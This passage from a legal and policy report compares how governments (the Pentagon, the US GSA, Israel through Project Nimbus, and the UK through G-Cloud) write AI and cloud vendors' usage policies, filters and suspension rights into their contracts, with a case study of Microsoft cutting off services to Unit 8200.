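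The amendment still has weak points. Its first sentence begins "Consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer could argue that it permits lawful surveillance. The second sentence, on what the Pentagon "understands this limitation to prohibit", however, supports OpenAI's stricter reading. Both sentences cover only intentional conduct, so they do not address Anthropic's worry about a model collecting more than its user intended.

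According to OpenAI, the Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the company's services without a new agreement.

The published clauses do not specify who decides whether a use was lawful or whether the Pentagon has crossed a limit. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract over a violation, "as with any contract", but it would first have to discover the violation. It is better placed to do so than Anthropic, which could neither see nor block what the military did with Claude Gov. OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, the company operates and updates its own classifiers (automated filters that check requests and answers), and it has security-cleared engineers and safety researchers involved in the work.

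OpenAI's claim to stronger enforcement is therefore better supported than its claim to have kept the same limits. But the enforcement claim rests partly on OpenAI's own description, because the published clauses do not include the "full discretion" it says it has over the filters. If a filter blocked a lawful request, the Pentagon could cite its permission for all lawful purposes, and the published text does not establish whether that permission or OpenAI's discretion would prevail. Since September, the Pentagon has also been able to cite the D.C. Circuit's ruling that restrictions built into a model can amount to a supply chain risk.

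OpenAI also relies on cloud-only deployment to rule out fully autonomous weapons, which it says would need a model running on the weapon itself. That is true of a drone that must fight without a radio link, but one with a working link could send images to a data centre and receive a target in return. Cloud-only deployment therefore reduces the risk but does not remove it.

According to Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, ChatGPT uninstalls rose by nearly 300 percent in the days after the announcement. Critics asked why the Pentagon would accept terms from OpenAI that it had just rejected from Anthropic. The published text suggests that it did not accept those terms on weapons, because it promised to follow rules that it can largely rewrite. It did make a concession on surveillance, though an easy one if, as OpenAI says, the Pentagon already considered mass domestic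 surveillance illegal and had no plans for it.

### Google, xAI and the agreements of May

Google reached an agreement with the Pentagon in April, and xAI also has one. Reports of a wider group of agreements followed on 1 May. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company, but that request does not show that the others received or wanted those terms.

Under Hegseth's January memorandum, the later agreements should contain an any-lawful-use clause unless someone granted an exception. But the clause alone is little evidence of what limits a supplier has kept. OpenAI's contract has one too, alongside a surveillance clause that probably adds to existing law, and filters that the company says it controls.

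The memorandum does not settle any of the three points of comparison for Google, xAI and the May group. A contract might say only that a model is "not intended" for some purpose, which would be much weaker than forbidding it. It might forbid the purpose but let the Pentagon judge whether it had complied. Or it might contain no promise about use but let the vendor keep filters that block that purpose. Any claim that these suppliers have OpenAI's limits, or that they gave up every limit, would be a guess.

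### The GSA's March draft

The GSA's clause matters beyond the Pentagon because many agencies buy through GSA contracts. The first draft of clause 552.239-7001, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared on 6 March. The agency meant to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule, its large set of standing contracts with commercial suppliers.

The draft's dates make it less likely that it was a response to the dispute with Anthropic, although it came a week after the break and uses nearly the same phrase as Hegseth's memorandum. The text is labeled February 2026, and Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) dates the initial draft to January.

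Under the draft, a contractor would have granted the government an irrevocable, royalty-free licence to use its AI system for the length of the contract and "for any lawful Government purpose". A supplier that objected to an agency's use of the system could not have withdrawn the licence. The licence alone would still have left the supplier's filters running, so the draft also said that the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's discretionary policies.

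The GSA added that the rule did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numerical values a model acquires in training. A supplier would have had to switch off a filter or rewrite the standing instructions that tell a model what to decline, but it could have left in place refusals the model had learned in training. The draft therefore would not have guaranteed an answer to every lawful request.

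The draft also placed the new clause in the schedule of supplies and services, the part of a contract that describes what the government is buying. The GSA's standard terms for commercial purchases, *552.212-4*, give that schedule the highest precedence. The draft stated that the clause would prevail over any conflicting policy or commercial agreement of the contractor or of a "Service Provider".

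The draft clause defined a Service Provider as any company that "directly or indirectly provides, operates, or licenses" an AI system without being a party to the contract. It made the contractor responsible for that company's compliance with the whole clause, so a small reseller would have been responsible for the compliance of a large AI developer.

The last major provision required contractors to use "only American AI Systems" and banned any AI component made, developed or controlled by a non-US entity. The draft took its definition of American AI from M-25-22, a 2025 memorandum on AI purchasing issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The memorandum tells agencies to maximise their use of American AI, and the GSA's draft turned that preference into a ban on foreign AI. Taken literally, the draft would have excluded an American product because of one open-source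 AI component written abroad.

The final paragraph let an agency and a contractor agree to revise certain parts of the clause, including the licence and the rule against refusals, when placing an order. The broadest permission was therefore a default that a supplier with enough bargaining power could negotiate away. The rules on precedence, Service Providers and American AI could not be changed this way.

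### The June revision

After industry asked for more time, the GSA extended the comment deadline from 20 March to 3 April, according to Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). It then left the clause out of the contract update planned for the spring. The agency published the new draft on 17 June with a notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), that left open whether it would use formal rulemaking or a quicker route.

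Several law firms compared the two drafts, among them Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, and Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). These are the main differences:

| Provision | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| When the clause applies | Any contract for AI capabilities | When a large language model processes government data, except in common commercial products or where the model is incidental |
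| Government's licence | Irrevocable, for any lawful government purpose | Irrevocable, but only for the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order |
| Refusals based on supplier policy | Forbidden, though without any duty to retrain | No such rule |
| Precedence | Clause controls over conflicting commercial terms | Clause controls over conflicting commercial terms |
| Companies behind the contractor | Contractor answers for every Service Provider | Four defined roles, each with its own set of duties |
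| Foreign AI | Banned, down to components | Contractors must maximise use of US-controlled models; incidental foreign components allowed if they bring no security or foreign-control risk |
| Political neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to ensure it | A duty to ensure it |
| Changes for a single order | By agreement, for some paragraphs | Only with the contracting officer's written authorisation |
| Cost of removing a model after a neutrality breach | Contractor liable, with no cap | Contractor liable up to a cap, after notice and a failure to fix the problem |

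The precedence rule stayed much the same from March to June, but the narrower licence changed its effect. Wiley lists precedence as an addition in June, but the March draft already had it. In March the top-ranked document allowed every lawful use, so almost any ban in a vendor's usage policy would have conflicted with it and been overridden. In June the licence was "strictly limited to the specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract or order, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). A vendor's ban would then conflict with the licence only if it prevented something the order covered.

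An agency's power over the vendor's policy would therefore depend on how it described the work. An official who wrote "general analytical support" might gain broader rights than one who listed four specific tasks. That would give agencies a reason to write vague orders, even though memorandum M-25-22 says they "must communicate clear and specific requirements" to AI vendors. A trade association later quoted that passage back to the GSA.

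The June licence also covered only the product's "commercially available features" and functions, unless the contract specified otherwise. This helps a vendor that sells the same filtered model to everyone, because an agency could hardly claim that an unfiltered version was commercially available if the vendor had never sold one.

Some pressure on refusals remained. In July 2025 President Trump had ordered agencies not to buy AI models that incorporate "ideological biases or social agendas", and both GSA drafts contained "Unbiased AI Principles" to carry this out. Pullin and colleagues warned that the stricter June wording could cause trouble for contractors whose AI suppliers build in content moderation. They advised contractors to record the government-related questions that commercial models declined to answer. Declining a question probably would not have breached a duty of neutrality,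 but a contractor facing termination and the cost of removing the model would not want to risk a dispute over it.

### What industry still disliked

The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower licence but asked for further changes. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, wanted the GSA to delete the word "irrevocable", which it said conflicted with standard contracting practice. Even a narrow irrevocable licence weakens a usage policy, because a vendor normally enforces its policy by threatening to end access.

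Much of the criticism came from companies that sell products built on other companies' models. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) explained that the clause would take precedence over a contractor's commercial agreements but would not give the contractor any power over the AI developer. According to the Coalition, major developers use non-negotiable standard terms and do not sign separate assurances for each customer's contract. A contractor could owe the government an audit log or a disclosure that only the developer could provide.

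This is industry's strongest objection, and it applies equally to usage restrictions. A reseller can promise an agency that it may use a model for some purpose, but the reseller does not control the developer's filters. The Coalition proposed limiting the precedence rule to the security, integrity and confidentiality of government data. It also suggested that the GSA negotiate directly with the leading AI companies and publish a list of those whose terms it had accepted. The second proposal would do more about usage restrictions, because the government would be negotiating with the companies that can change them. Those companies could still refuse, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon.

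The Business Software Alliance objected to the foreign-AI rule because developers routinely fine-tune open-source models, distil them into smaller versions and relabel them, and each step obscures where a model came from. A contractor might be unable to tell whether its product contained foreign AI, let alone whether a foreign government had influence over it. The Alliance thought even the softened June rule would effectively ban open-source software. That seems overstated, since the revision expressly allowed incidental foreign components, but it gave no test for "incidental", so companies had reason to worry. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among those objecting to the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

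### The clause now in force

The GSA issued the final text at the end of September, after receiving more than 75 comments over the summer. It used a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its regulations for a whole category of contracts without first making a formal rule. The clause took effect on 19 October. The GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule in a 6 November update, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Contracting officers may also choose to add it to existing contracts. As of 27 November, formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, was still to come (Zava, 2026, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*).

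The final clause applies when the government buys a language model, a chatbot or another product in which such a model is a material feature, and the product handles government data. It expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools, which the June draft might have exempted as common commercial products. It generally leaves out AI that contractors use internally. The clause overrides any conflicting contractor policy or terms of service, including "click-wrap" terms that a user accepts by pressing a button.

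The GSA said it did not expect to publish a line-by-line comparison with the June draft. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes many changes from that draft but none to the licence, so the June limit on purposes probably survives. FedScoop's reporter would have been unlikely to overlook a return of "any lawful Government purpose".

Several changes favoured suppliers. The GSA replaced the duty to ensure neutrality with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to have the model respond factually. It also capped a contractor's liability for the cost of removing a model at 25% of the affected order, and dropped the four roles. A contractor now has to pass duties on only to subcontractors that handle government data, much as Nvidia had asked when it wrote that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship". Will (2026) reported in *'Hallelujah'*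 that some commenters on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

The government also gained a broader right to suspend use of a model. The June version let it do so until the supplier had fixed performance problems, whereas the final clause lets it do so "at any time". An agency that is tired of a model's refusals can therefore stop using it without proving a breach. Suspension is far milder than the designation the Pentagon imposed on Anthropic, and it may be all that most agencies need.

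The clause also addresses a fear the Pentagon raised in court, that a supplier might change a model's behaviour through an update. A contractor has seven days to tell the government about any material change that significantly increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes the model perform worse. Zava singles out the combination of such notice, access to the successor model and the buyer's right to run its own tests. These terms would let an agency test a new model before depending on it, though they would not expose every hidden change.

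### One purchase under each version

Suppose a federal investigative agency orders an AI assistant for case files from a reseller through the GSA. The reseller built the tool on an American developer's model, which runs in the developer's cloud, and added an open-source AI search component written in France. The developer's usage policy forbids tracking a person's location without consent, and the reseller's terms repeat the ban. The order describes the work as searching and summarising case files. An investigator then asks the tool to reconstruct a suspect's movements from phone records the agency lawfully holds.

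Without a special AI clause, the ban on location tracking would probably apply. The reseller's terms rank low in the GSA's order of precedence, but nothing ranked above them gives the agency the right to use the tool for tracking.

Under the March draft, the investigator could go ahead. The licence for any lawful purpose would override the location ban, and a filter enforcing the developer's policy would not be allowed to block the request. But the reseller would owe the government an answer from a model whose filter it could not switch off, and the developer could accuse it of breaking the usage policy and cut off its access. The agency and the reseller could have avoided this conflict by agreeing to keep the location ban for this order. The reseller would also have had to remove the French component before selling the tool at all.

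Under the June draft, the outcome would depend on how the order described the work. Reconstructing someone's movements arguably goes beyond searching and summarising files, in which case the licence would not cover it and the location ban would stand. If the agency had written "location analysis" into the order, the licence would cover the request and the clause would override the ban. Even then, the agency would be entitled only to the tool's commercially available functions, and no rule would prohibit the model from refusing. The French component could probably stay if it was incidental and posed no security or foreign-control risk.

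The October clause should lead to the same result on the investigator's request, assuming the June licence survived. If a ban conflicted with the order, the reseller could not make it binding by having each investigator click "I agree". The developer would count as a subcontractor because the agency's data passes through its cloud, so the reseller would have to pass the relevant duties on to it. If the reseller ran a downloadable model on its own servers, the model's developer would never handle the data and would owe nothing under the clause. The reseller would also control the filters and could remove them if the model's licence allowed. With the cloud model, the agency could hold the reseller to its contract, but only the developer could unblock the request.

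## Israel: one customer, two kinds of cloud contract

The Israeli government buys cloud computing, including AI services, from Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Google and Amazon supply it under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract that Israel awarded in 2021, largely on its own terms. Microsoft lost that tender and kept selling to the Ministry of Defense under separate contracts that include Microsoft's ordinary usage policy. In September 2025 Microsoft relied on that policy to cut off some services to a military intelligence unit. Neither Google nor Amazon has publicly done anything similar.

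### What the published Nimbus documents establish

Israel posted a 63-page overview of the Nimbus tender on its procurement website, so part of the arrangement is public. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* quotes the main provision, which says that Israel "has adjusted" the winning suppliers' service agreements and that only the resulting "Adjusted Terms of Service" govern the cloud services. The overview also says the government "may make any use of any service" in a supplier's catalogue.

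Israel replaced the standard service agreements with adjusted terms, so a vendor's usage policy applies only if those terms repeat it. Outsiders cannot check whether they do because the Finance Ministry refused to release the terms, calling them confidential.

A second contract document covers a "digital marketplace" through which Israeli agencies can get other companies' software on Google's cloud. It bars restrictions "of any kind, including 'permitted use' rules" on anything offered there. This affects companies that never signed the Nimbus contract, such as Palantir, whose data analysis product Foundry is listed there. A software maker wanting to keep its own usage policy would presumably have to stay out of the marketplace or leave Google to deal with the conflict.

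The tender overview also limits which cloud providers public bodies can use. The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* describes an appendix listing organisations that must use the two winners for any cloud services they need. They include the Bank of Israel and two state-owned arms manufacturers, Israel Aerospace Industries and Rafael. An office that prefers another provider must ask two government committees for an exemption.

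### What the leaks add

The harshest terms are known only from leaks. In October 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian reported on Israeli Finance Ministry documents that included a final version of the contract. According to their article, republished by The Wire, the contract bars Google and Amazon from restricting Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaches the companies' own terms or the companies later change their policies. A company that cut Israel off would face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties, though the article gives no amounts. A ministry analysis lists only three limits on the government: it may not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology.

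In substance, this resembles the any-lawful-use clause the Pentagon later demanded, with Israeli law as the standard. It also takes away the vendor's power to suspend service.

The officials who drafted the contract worried that a foreign court might order the companies to stop serving Israel, or that the companies might decide to stop under pressure from employees and shareholders. The ban on suspension addresses the second risk but can do little about the first, since a contract with Israel does not release an American company from an American court order.

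The officials reportedly settled for being secretly warned if a court ordered a cloud company to hand over Israel's data. Courts often forbid the company to tell its customer about such an order. Under the leaked terms, a company under such a gag order must send Israel a payment in shekels that encodes the dialling code of the country concerned. If a US court (dialling code +1) ordered Amazon to hand over a ministry's files and keep quiet about it, Amazon would pay 1,000 shekels within 24 hours of the transfer. For Italy (+39), the payment would be 3,900 shekels. A company that concluded it could not reveal even the country would pay 100,000 shekels.

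The payment would come after the company had handed over the files, so it would alert Israel to the disclosure but not prevent it. Former US prosecutors and other lawyers told The Guardian that the arrangement was highly unusual and might break the secrecy order it was meant to get around. The Israeli drafters also noted that their demands "might collide" with US law and leave the companies to choose which obligation to violate.

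In a leaked email from December 2020, before Google won the contract, Google lawyer Edward du Boulay warned executives that they would have to accept "a non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government", The Intercept reported. He wrote that Israel could change the contract unilaterally and that Google would have almost no ability to sue for damages over breaches of the permitted uses.

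| Reported term | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Adjusted terms replace the vendors' standard service agreements | Published tender overview |
| Government may use any service in the catalogue in any way | Published tender overview |
| Listed bodies must buy their cloud services from Google or Amazon | Published tender overview |
| No "permitted use" rules for third-party software in the marketplace | Separate contract document quoted by The Intercept |
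| Israel can change the contract unilaterally; Google can hardly sue over misuse | Leaked email by a Google lawyer, written before the award |
| No suspension or restriction, even for a breach of the vendor's own terms, on pain of penalties | Leaked Finance Ministry documents |
| Coded payments to reveal secret foreign data orders | Leaked Finance Ministry documents |

### What the companies say about Nimbus

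Google has described the contract very differently. In 2024 it repeatedly told reporters that Nimbus serves Israeli ministries "who agree to comply with our Terms of Service and Acceptable Use Policy", and linked to the public versions of both documents. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, told employees the same thing that October. Google also says the work is "not directed at" highly sensitive or classified computing, or at military uses connected with weapons or intelligence.

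The first claim is hard to reconcile with an official document under which only the adjusted terms apply. Both could be true if the adjusted terms reproduce Google's usual policy, but Google declined to discuss them with The Intercept. The claim about military work is less definite, because a contract can be "directed at" ordinary office computing and also permit many other uses. Israel's Finance Ministry announced in 2021 that Nimbus would serve the defence establishment, and the list of obligatory customers includes two companies that make missiles and drones.

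Google and Amazon both denied legal wrongdoing after the October 2025 leak, according to Android Authority's *Google calls allegations of 'secret code' in international cloud services deal 'absurd'* (2025). Google called the idea that it would evade its legal obligations "categorically wrong", and Amazon said it had no processes for circumventing confidentiality duties. But neither company answered questions about whether it had ever sent a coded payment, according to the article republished by The Wire.

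These answers do not address the ban on suspending service. Google would not comment on which of Israel's demands it had accepted, and Amazon does not discuss customers without their consent. The Finance Ministry called the suggestion that it makes companies break the law "baseless", but said both suppliers are "bound by stringent contractual obligations that safeguard Israel's vital interests". This does not confirm the ban, but it fits the leaked version better than Google's account of an ordinary customer on ordinary terms.

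### Microsoft's terms and its first review

Microsoft's contracts gave it much more freedom to act. In a statement published in May and updated in August, Microsoft (2025) describes its dealings with the Ministry of Defense as "a standard commercial relationship". The ministry had accepted the company's Acceptable Use Policy and AI code of conduct, as other customers do.

Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence service, had concluded that it lacked the infrastructure to hold an entire population's phone calls, according to Berger (2025) in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*. From 2022 it reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, though it is unclear whether all of it belonged to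 Unit 8200. Ynetnews' *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?*, summarising The Guardian, traces the arrangement to a 2021 meeting between the unit's commander and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Microsoft says Nadella did not know what kind of data the unit meant to store.

Microsoft first examined the Israeli military's use of its products after press reports and employee complaints in early 2025. Its staff and an outside firm interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. In May, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI services to harm people in Gaza, or that the defense ministry had broken its terms. It acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what happened in the government's Nimbus cloud, which other companies run.

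Neither blind spot explains what the review missed. The calls were reportedly stored on Azure, in Microsoft's data centres, and Microsoft later found supporting evidence in its own business records.

### The cut-off of September 2025

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported on the store of intercepted calls, in a joint investigation with +972 Magazine. Nine days later Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate, and said its standard terms prohibited such use. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled" a set of services to a unit of the Ministry of Defense.

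Smith said the investigators had worked from Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They had not opened any of the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. They had found support for "elements of The Guardian's reporting", including information about the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands.

Microsoft based its September finding on its ban on using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In May it had described the same terms mainly as a ban on causing harm, and had looked for evidence that someone had been hurt. A ban on mass surveillance is easier to enforce from billing records and emails, because the vendor need not trace a stored call to an air strike. The September finding did not reverse the earlier one about harm. Smith did not address the claim, made by intelligence sources to The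 Guardian, that the military had used the calls to choose targets.

Smith did not quite declare a breach, but Microsoft later said that some of the ministry's use of Azure storage and AI services "violated our terms of service", according to a statement quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *International law experts caution Microsoft of potential civil and criminal liability*.

Microsoft disabled only specified subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, the ministry was still buying software, professional services, Azure cloud services and AI services, including language translation. Unit 8200 had reportedly used Azure for translation, so Microsoft seems to have withdrawn particular accounts rather than a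 type of tool. In May 2026, Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud* complained that the company had never disclosed exactly which services it had suspended and which remained.

### Departures and new procedures in 2026

In May 2026 Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft's Israeli office, announced that he was leaving after four years. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* attributed his departure to an inquiry into whether local managers had been open with headquarters about how the Ministry of Defense used Microsoft's systems. Several managers in the office's governance department also left. Globes reported that Microsoft France would run the office temporarily, but company sources denied this to Ynetnews.

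If the suspicion was right, it would help explain the first review, which depended heavily on what employees told the investigators. But these reports rely on unnamed sources, and Microsoft declined to comment on them. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) notes that the June summary does not mention the departures.

The summary leaves the September findings unchanged. It adds that Microsoft had given the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms, but does not describe any answer. It also lists five improvements:

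- a better review of national security work before signing a contract
- closer oversight of employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States
- periodic reviews of the usage policy and its application as circumstances change
- more guidance for employees on what the policy allows
- a new channel, anonymous if they wish, for employees to report concerns

None of these lets Microsoft see what a customer stores, so the company will still depend on its own records and on people willing to speak up. The review of clearances may matter more than it sounds, because an employee bound by another government's secrecy rules may be unable to tell headquarters what a customer is doing.

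### Why Microsoft acted and the others did not

Contract wording explains part of the difference. Microsoft's terms let it suspend services. If the leaked documents are accurate, Google and Amazon had promised not to suspend theirs and would face heavy penalties if they did. The drafters wanted to prevent suspensions, and Google and Amazon reportedly won the contract over Microsoft partly because they accepted these terms.

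A company with the right to suspend a customer may still not use it. Unit 8200 had reportedly been storing calls on Azure for about three years before Microsoft acted, even though Microsoft says its terms prohibited this. There is no public sign that Google or Amazon ever wanted to cut Israel off but couldn't because of the contract, and outsiders can't tell whether a company is unable to suspend a customer or unwilling to. The US digital rights group EFF reported in April 2026 that Amazon had ignored its letters about Nimbus, while Google had repeatedly promised answers and sent none.

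Press exposure has the best evidence behind it. Smith thanked The Guardian and acknowledged that its sources had information Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". A 2026 shareholder proposal published by the faith-based advocacy group IPJC makes the same point more critically, saying that journalists found misuse that the company's own human rights checks had missed. But publicity alone was not enough. The review that followed an Associated Press investigation in February 2025 cleared the ministry. The August report gave Microsoft a specific kind of data and a named unit to look for.

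Journalists have not published a comparably specific account of one unit using Google's or Amazon's cloud in a prohibited way under Nimbus. EFF concedes that conclusive public evidence "has not yet emerged for all the companies", but argues that a vendor working in a war zone should act on credible risk without waiting for proof. The ban on suspending service has therefore never been publicly tested.

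Microsoft faced strong pressure from staff. Protesters interrupted its developer conference in May 2025 and broke into Smith's office in August. According to The New Arab, a dozen employees lost their jobs or were arrested after protests. Google also faced sit-ins over Nimbus, fired 50 employees it said had taken part, and kept the contract, so protest alone cannot explain why the companies behaved differently. It may well have had more effect at Microsoft, whose managers could give the protesters some of what they wanted without breaking a contract.

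European law is the most speculative explanation. Microsoft stored the calls in the Netherlands and reportedly in Ireland, whereas Nimbus requires data centres in Israel, partly to keep government data away from foreign regulators. Globes and Ynetnews report that Microsoft feared lawsuits or regulatory penalties in Europe. That fear would be sensible, and Smith's short statement does mention the Dutch storage. However, he based the decision on Microsoft's own terms and on a principle the company says it has applied for more than two decades, and did not cite European law.

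These explanations are hard to separate because Microsoft had a different contract from the other two companies, stored the data in a different place and faced a far more detailed accusation. Most plausibly, the August report gave Microsoft a reason to act and its contract left it free to do so. Pressure from staff, investors and European law probably made it harder for Microsoft to do nothing, but how much harder is unknown.

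Google and Amazon, unlike Anthropic with Claude Gov, run the systems their customer uses. They could presumably shut off an account, but the leaked contract forbids it. Microsoft had both the right and the ability to do so, but until August 2025 it did not know what the customer was doing.

### Where the data went

When Microsoft stopped storing the calls and withdrew its AI tools, it could not prevent Unit 8200 from keeping copies. Israeli military officials told the local press that the unit had expected the decision and backed up its data, and that the military's capabilities had suffered "no damage". The unit had about seven weeks between The Guardian's August report and the cut-off. The Decoder, citing The Guardian, writes that the data appeared to leave the Netherlands after the report. The joint letter published by Access Now alleges that Microsoft itself helped move it to Israel.

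Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the calls to Amazon's cloud. In its June summary, Microsoft cited public reporting that the ministry "apparently planned to transfer the data at issue to a competing cloud platform". Nobody has publicly confirmed that the transfer took place. Globes reported estimates in May 2026 that defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, but those estimates concern much more than the stored phone calls.

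Amazon's published policy also forbids customers from violating other people's rights or causing serious harm. If the calls did go to Amazon, that policy would probably offer little protection, because the leaked terms would bar Amazon from enforcing it and Amazon says it has no "visibility" into what its customers run. A warning from Microsoft to Amazon could not have settled the matter either, because Microsoft had never opened the files and its finding bound only its own customer.

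The cut-off did cause problems for Israel. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported in October 2026 on US court filings in the prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, who is accused of taking part in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, had collected 50 recordings from al-Muhtadi's telephone lines and given six to the FBI. A Shin Bet representative told the FBI that Israeli authorities had been unable to access the original recordings since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked the cloud services that held them. Al-Muhtadi asked the court to halt the authentication of the six copies. No ruling had been reported by mid-October.

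The filing undercuts the claim that the unit lost nothing, at least for these recordings. It also shows that a suspension can affect work the vendor had no evident reason to stop. Microsoft wanted to end mass surveillance, but the suspension also complicated a terrorism prosecution in Microsoft's own country. A vendor that investigates without opening the customer's files can hardly tell which of the millions of calls belong in a criminal case.

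Giving notice involves a similar trade-off. A vendor that investigates openly and without reading its customer's files gives the customer time to copy everything and leave. An immediate cut-off would be harder to evade but more dangerous if the accusation were wrong, particularly in wartime. Berger urges companies to be "extraordinarily cautious" about cutting off a security agency's data, and warns that if they do it often, states may stop relying on private suppliers, especially foreign ones.

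Berger also sees companies as a valuable check on surveillance, because courts and internal watchdogs tend to defer to security agencies. But a company's power to limit a customer depends on how much the customer needs that particular vendor, and Israel already had two large suppliers that had reportedly agreed not to impose such limits.

Microsoft's contract with the Ministry of Defense was due for renewal at the end of 2026. Globes expected a smaller deal, mainly for simple applications such as desktop software. Berger had asked whether a company that objects to surveillance on its cloud should also worry about Word, Excel and Windows. Under the deal Globes expected, Microsoft would have few other products left to withdraw.

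## United Kingdom and Australia: memoranda and model clauses

Neither the UK nor Australia is known to have clashed with an AI vendor over a usage policy. Both governments have signed memoranda of understanding with American AI companies, but these are not legally binding and do not mention permitted uses. The rules on usage policies are in the standard contracts that each government publishes for its buyers. The UK's cloud contract lets a supplier's usage policy bind the buyer but restricts how the supplier can enforce it. Under an Australian template for AI contracts, the policy applies only if the buyer has agreed to it in writing.

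### Three British memoranda

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed all three British memoranda in 2025. In the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), signed in February, DSIT and Anthropic agreed to explore how AI could help people find government information and services online. They also planned to continue joint research with the UK's AI Security Institute.

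DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), published in July, was more ambitious, envisaging AI models throughout government and listing "justice, defence and security" among the possible areas of work. It does not address permitted uses, although OpenAI's current usage policy requires the company's approval for national security uses. The closest provision is a plan to explore deployment "in line with the UK's safety standards and guidelines", which are the government's standards rather than OpenAI's.

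DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) followed in December and runs for 36 months. Google agreed to explore a "Gemini for Government" offer for departments and to give British scientists priority access to some of its research tools. This memorandum is the most careful about procurement, providing that taking part will neither help nor harm Google in any competition for contracts.

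None of the three memoranda grants the government an exception to a vendor's policy or reserves a right to every lawful use. Any restrictions on the products departments use would have to come from the contracts for those products. Anthropic says DSIT chose it to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with help for jobseekers. OpenAI's GPT-4o already sorts public responses to government consultations, according to DSIT's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*. Neither use is close to anything the vendors forbid, so the lack of a dispute over them is little evidence of what the government would accept in policing or defence.

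### Where a usage policy ranks in the UK's cloud contract

Public bodies in the UK can buy cloud services through G-Cloud, a framework contract. The government agrees the main terms with many suppliers at once, and each buyer then places its own order. The latest version, G-Cloud 15, began on 29 October 2026. In its *G-Cloud 15 Supplier Information Session 2025* (2025), the Crown Commercial Service, the government's central purchasing body, told prospective suppliers that they could use their own terms, which would rank "higher in the order of precedence".

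The full ranking is in the order form, Crown Commercial Service's *Framework Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Call-Off Schedules)* (2025):

| Rank | Document |
|---|---|
| 1 | The order form, including any special terms for that order |
| 2 | Definitions |
| 3 | Special terms that adapt the framework to cloud services |
| 4 | The supplier's terms, including its acceptable use policy |
| 5 | Other schedules, such as security, the detailed specification and the optional Ministry of Defence terms |
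| 6 | The government's general terms |
| 7 | The supplier's descriptions of its services |
| 8 | The supplier's tender, if the buyer includes it |

(The last two can move up the list where they offer the buyer a better deal.)

A usage policy has this rank only if the order form names it. On the form, the buyer enters either the policy's title and a link or "Not Applicable". Once the policy is part of the order, a special term in Crown Commercial Service's *Framework Award Form* (2025) requires the buyer and its users to comply with it. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has prepared for this by naming its Acceptable Use Policy as one of its standard terms in the terms it filed for G-Cloud 15 (AWS, 2026).

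A published document shows that the British government has accepted vendors' usage policies in principle, but with conditions. Any part of a policy that contains an indemnity, or that materially shifts liability or risk towards the buyer, has no effect. Terms that an official accepts by clicking a button while using the service have no effect either.

The framework also bars a supplier from amending its usage policy during an order without the buyer's written consent. The supplier can propose changes to its licence or service levels on 30 days' notice, but that procedure does not cover the usage policy. Any new version that the Crown Commercial Service agrees to applies only to later orders, so a vendor that rewrites its policy every few months could have British customers on several versions at once. AWS's filing links to the live web page for its policy, so a careful buyer would attach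 a dated copy to the order.

### What the supplier can do about a breach

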